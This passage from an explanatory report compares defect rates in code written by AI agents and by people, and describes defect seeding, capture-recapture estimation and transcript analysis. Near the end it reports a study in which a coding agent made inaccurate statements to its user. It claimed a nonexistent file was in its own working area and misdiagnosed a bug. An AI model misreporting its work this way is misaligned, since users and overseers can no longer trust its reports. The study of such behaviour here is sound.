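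In an earlier evaluation, only 39% of the commits the tracing tool flagged had introduced a bug, and the tool missed a third of all bug-introducing commits. Errors on that scale can hide a real difference between agents and people. Suppose 10% of people's pull requests and 15% of agents' introduce a bug, and the tool wrongly flags harmless ones equally often in both groups. It would then flag about 17% of people's pull requests and 20% of agents', so a rate that is really 50% higher would look only 16% higher. However, equal errors in both groups would not make agents look better than people.

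Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched 180 million repositories for traces of agents. For three agents, they compared how often projects reverted (undid) the agent's commits and people's commits. They also checked how often the commit before a person's bug fix, in the same file, was the agent's. A ratio below 1 in the last column means this happened less often than the agent's share of all commits would predict.

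| Agent | Agent's commits reverted | People's commits reverted | Agent's commits before a person's bug fix, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

Khosravani and Mockus call the last column their weakest evidence. Their database lacks 15% to 46% of later commits, so the commit that appears to come before a fix often isn't the true one. The column also leaves out any bug that an agent fixed.

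*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and found that the same agent had written 69.6% of the later fixes. The odds that a merge needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people in the same repositories. If 10% of people's merges needed a fix, about 15% of agents' merges would. The merges that later needed fixing looked almost the same as the others when they were merged.

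*When AI Code Doesn't Stick* (Oukay, Begoug and colleagues, 2026) examines why projects undo agents' changes, though it gives no figures for people. In 500 reverting commits, unintended side effects and overengineering together accounted for 22.33% of the causes, about the same as incorrect behaviour at 22.13%. Side effects are a particular concern in an assembled program because they can occur in a module that the agent never opened.

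The comparison most favourable to AI-assisted code comes from Mergify, which sells a merge queue. In *AI-assisted PRs break main half as often as human ones*, Danjou reports that, across about 153,000 merges by some 160 teams, 1.9% of AI-assisted pull requests would have broken the main branch, compared with 4.4% of the others. The queue detected these failures and kept them out, so the figures don't measure faults that passed its tests. Mergify also recognises only AI tools that label their commits, so the comparison group includes some AI-written code.

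Team size made a much bigger difference in the Mergify data. About one merge in 130 broke the main branch in teams of two to five engineers, compared with one in eight in teams of 40 or more. Mergify has an interest in this result, since it suggests that large teams need a merge queue. The result is still plausible, because large teams have more changes in progress at once, as do many agents working in parallel.

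### Why agents may look no worse

Agents may simply get easier work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that projects used agents most for documentation, dependency updates and tests, and a correction to the documentation is unlikely to break the program. The researchers did not match the two groups by type of task when they counted bugs.

Khosravani and Mockus also think the choice of tasks explains their results. In projects that used Claude Code, 41.8% of people's commits mentioned a bug fix, compared with 55.4% of Claude Code's own commits. This shows that agents do different work, but not that the work is easier, since repairing a bug can be harder than adding a feature. The work also depends on how people use the agent. New features made up 45% of the classified pull requests by the agent Devin, but 21% of the commits it made directly.

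The idea that reviewers examine agents' code more closely has less support. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' sample, agents' pull requests received 2.24 comments on average and people's received 1.54, but the median was one for both, and projects merged the agents' work slightly faster. Companies may be stricter than open-source projects. Danjou says that many teams have added extra review for AI-written code, and he advises them to stop because the code breaks the main branch less often. But the code may break it less often because of the extra review.

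Smaller changes don't explain the results. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no significant difference in the number of lines changed. In Mergify's data, AI-assisted pull requests were larger, averaging 137 changed lines compared with 84, yet they broke the main branch less often in every size group. They also broke it less often in 21 of the 27 repositories where the rates differed, so a few unusual repositories don't explain the gap.

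It is also possible that agents write better code, or at least correct more of their mistakes before submitting it. Testing this would require randomly assigning the same kinds of task to agents and people, which none of these studies did. The higher rate of fixes in *Who Finishes the Job?* is a reason for caution.

All these measures count only defects that somebody noticed. Suppose agents' code has 100 defects and human-written code has 60, but users and maintainers notice 20% of the defects in the agents' code and 40% of those in the human-written code, because they know the human-written code better. The measures would then count 20 defects for the agents and 24 for the people.

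The comparisons also mostly involve individual changes to existing projects, where people had already settled many of the interfaces, so they are a poor guide to a large program that agents have built from scratch. The owner of such a program needs data from the program itself to estimate how many defects remain.

### Seeding known defects

One method is to plant defects on purpose and see how many the usual checks find. If the planted defects are as hard to find as the real ones, the checks should find the same share of both:

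estimated real defects = real defects found × defects planted / planted defects found

Suppose someone plants 20 defects in a copy of the shop's program. The tests and reviewers find 15 of them, along with 45 real defects. The estimated total is 45 × 20 / 15 = 60 real defects, which would leave 15 undetected. This estimate is imprecise because so few defects were planted. A 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 53% to 89%, so from 6 to 40 real defects could remain.

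The agents and reviewers shouldn't know which defects are planted, and the copy must never go into a release. The person who plants the defects needs a list of their locations to tell them apart from real defects in the results.

The bigger difficulty is choosing realistic defects to plant. If the checks find 75% of the planted defects but only half of the real ones, the 45 real defects they found come from a total of 90, and 45 remain instead of the estimated 15.

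*An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors* (Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues, 2014) examined this problem at interfaces. Engineers often imitate a faulty component by making it return an error code or by changing a few bits of the data it passes on. Lanzaro and colleagues instead put 2,957 small faults, modelled on mistakes that had reached users of other software, into the code of three widely used libraries, including SQLite. They then recorded the incorrect data each faulty library passed to the program that called it.

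The resulting errors were often more extensive than the usual imitations of them. When a fault corrupted data at the interface, it affected more than eight bytes in 50% to 60% of cases, and the median was between 50 and 110 bytes, depending on the library. When a function returned a wrong value, it also corrupted other data in 75.2% of cases, which a tool that changes only the return value would not reproduce.

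In 443 of the experiments, the library passed on wrong data but the program still produced the right output. A test that checked only the output would have passed, although the same wrong data could cause a failure in a different program. Another 1,826 of the faults had no visible effect, so anyone who plants defects should first check that each one can change the program's behaviour.

Natella, Winter and colleagues repeated the work with ten programs in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces*. The faulty component often gave no error message, and most of the corrupted values were only slightly wrong. An error code is probably easier to notice than a slightly wrong value, so planted error codes would make the checks look better than they are. A single changed bit could have the opposite effect if it is harder to notice than the widespread damage from a real fault.

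Both experiments used artificial faults in C or C++ code, so even their "actual" errors were imitations, though more careful ones. For the shop, suitable defects would include rounding the tax on each item, leaving an old price in the cache, or sending cents to the accounting program. Mistakes the agents have already made and corrected are another good source, but they may be easier to find than the remaining defects, since somebody caught them.

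### Capture-recapture

Another method uses the overlap between the defects two reviewers find and needs no planted defects. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch have marks. Eick and colleagues adapted it to software inspections in 1992, treating the defects each inspector found as one catch. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), they applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs but didn't know the true number of defects in any of them.

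Suppose one reviewer finds 30 defects in the shop's program, another finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40%. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the defects, the total is 24 / 0.4 = 60. The general formula is:

estimated total = first reviewer's defects × second reviewer's defects / defects in common = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it | Total |
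|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| First reviewer missed it | 12 | 18 (estimated) | 30 |
| Total | 24 | 36 | 60 |

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 defects, so an estimated 18 remain. A common correction for small numbers gives a total of (31 × 25 / 13) − 1, or about 59. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from roughly 42 to 75, so anywhere from almost none to about 33 defects could remain.

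The formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find. If the reviewers share a blind spot, the estimate is too low. Suppose both read only the diffs and so miss another 20 defects that depend on unchanged files. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 80 and 38 defects remain.

Defects that are merely hard to find can also cause this problem. Suppose each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each of a program's 40 easy defects and a 10% chance of finding each of its 60 hard ones. On average, each reviewer finds 30 defects, 15 of which the other also finds. The estimate is again 60, although the program has 100 defects.

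Song's experiment used 150 planted errors, so the formula's estimate can be checked against the true total. Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors in their reviews. The formula gives a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102, which would leave 17 errors unfound, but 65 actually remained.

The estimate will be too high if some reports are false alarms or if two reports of the same defect are counted as different defects. If the second reviewer's 24 reports include six false alarms, only 18 are real, and the correct estimate is 30 × 18 / 12 = 45 instead of 60. If two matches are overlooked, the number in common falls from 12 to 10 and the estimate rises from 60 to 72. Someone therefore has to confirm every report and identify those that describe the same defect before using the formula.

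The estimate is also too high if the reviewers deliberately look in different places. If one starts from the code that provides an interface and the other from the code that uses it, they may find more defects in total, but the small overlap between their findings raises the estimate of how many remain. To produce a usable estimate, both reviewers need to review all of the same material without seeing each other's reports.

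More reviewers make better estimation methods possible. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes methods that account for some defects being harder to find than others. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate. Four AI reviews are cheap, but four sessions of the same model may all miss the same defects. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum, even after someone has removed the false alarms.

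### What session transcripts reveal

Both methods start from recorded defects, but a repository's history omits many defects. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) studied a 21,000-line Python tool that Claude had written entirely, including its tests. He had the commits and transcripts of many sessions, which showed every command the agent ran in them.

Leith looked for cases where a test failed, the agent edited something, and the test then passed. The agent's mutation tests produced the same pattern, so he had a model separate them from real mistakes. A person then checked every case the model called a defect.

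The agent wrote code on 105 occasions, and on 15 of them (14.3%) it made a mistake that it corrected before committing. Eight of the mistakes were in the tests and four were in the program. In the other three cases, the agent had changed the program correctly but had not updated a test that depended on it. None of these mistakes appear in the commit history. The 14.3% includes only mistakes that the agent's own tests caught, so the true rate was probably higher.

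Leith also checked what the agent had told its user. Two models compared about 3,900 statements with the code, the project's history and later results, and a person checked 400 of their verdicts. These are the results from one of the two models, and the other's were similar:

| Type of statement | Example | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| A simple fact | How many tests passed | 94.3% |
| An explanation of how the code works | Which function handles a field | 91.1% |
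| The cause of a problem | Why a file is missing | 89.3% |
| A proposed repair | Raising a limit | 79.4% |

The last figure understates accuracy because it counts a proposal as inaccurate if the user simply chose not to adopt it. Without those proposals, accuracy rises to 93.4%. Even with all proposed repairs excluded, 22% to 23% of the agent's responses contained at least one false statement.

In one case, the agent mentioned a file that had never existed, because every attempt to create it had failed. When the user couldn't find the file, the agent said it was in the agent's own separate working area, then ran the same command there and got the same error. In another case, the agent said that raising a limit would recover missing values. The user asked for a test, and even a limit 30 times as high recovered none, because the cause was a different bug.

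The results come from one project with one user, so other agents may be more or less reliable. They are still a good reason not to mark a defect as fixed just because an agent says it has found the cause. If an agent closed 42 defects and one diagnosis in ten was wrong, about four could remain.

### What a project should record

Leith could examine only 105 occasions, partly because the coding tool deletes transcripts after 30 days by default and he lost some before he noticed. A project needs to decide which records to keep before the work starts.

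| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Complete session transcripts, stored where agents can't edit them | Counting mistakes that agents corrected before a commit, and checking their claims |
| Each confirmed defect, with the session that introduced it and the check that found it | Seeing which checks find which defects, and which they miss |
| The modules someone had to read to understand the defect | Separating interface faults from implementation faults |
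| Each reviewer's findings before they see anyone else's, including false alarms | Capture-recapture |
| Planted defects and which checks found them | An estimate of the detection rate |
| The type and size of each task, who did it and who reviewed it | Fair comparisons between agents, and between agents and people |
| How much testing, review and use each module has had | Telling a sound module from one that nobody has examined |

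To count hidden failures, the project also has to save the results of each part's checks from just before the parts were joined. When someone later finds a defect in the assembled program, those results show whether it was a hidden failure. If a check had caught the defect and an agent ignored it, the defect doesn't count as hidden, and the project needs to fix how it handles failed checks.

For the shop's original mistake, the entry might look like this:

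| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Defect | Invoices are 100 times too high |
| Introduced | When the invoice module joined the order parser |
| Checks on the parts | All passed |
| Found by | The end-to-end test, two days later |
| Modules needed to understand it | Order parser and invoice module |
| Cause | No contract stated the unit |
| Proof of repair | The order for three mugs now comes to $65.29 |
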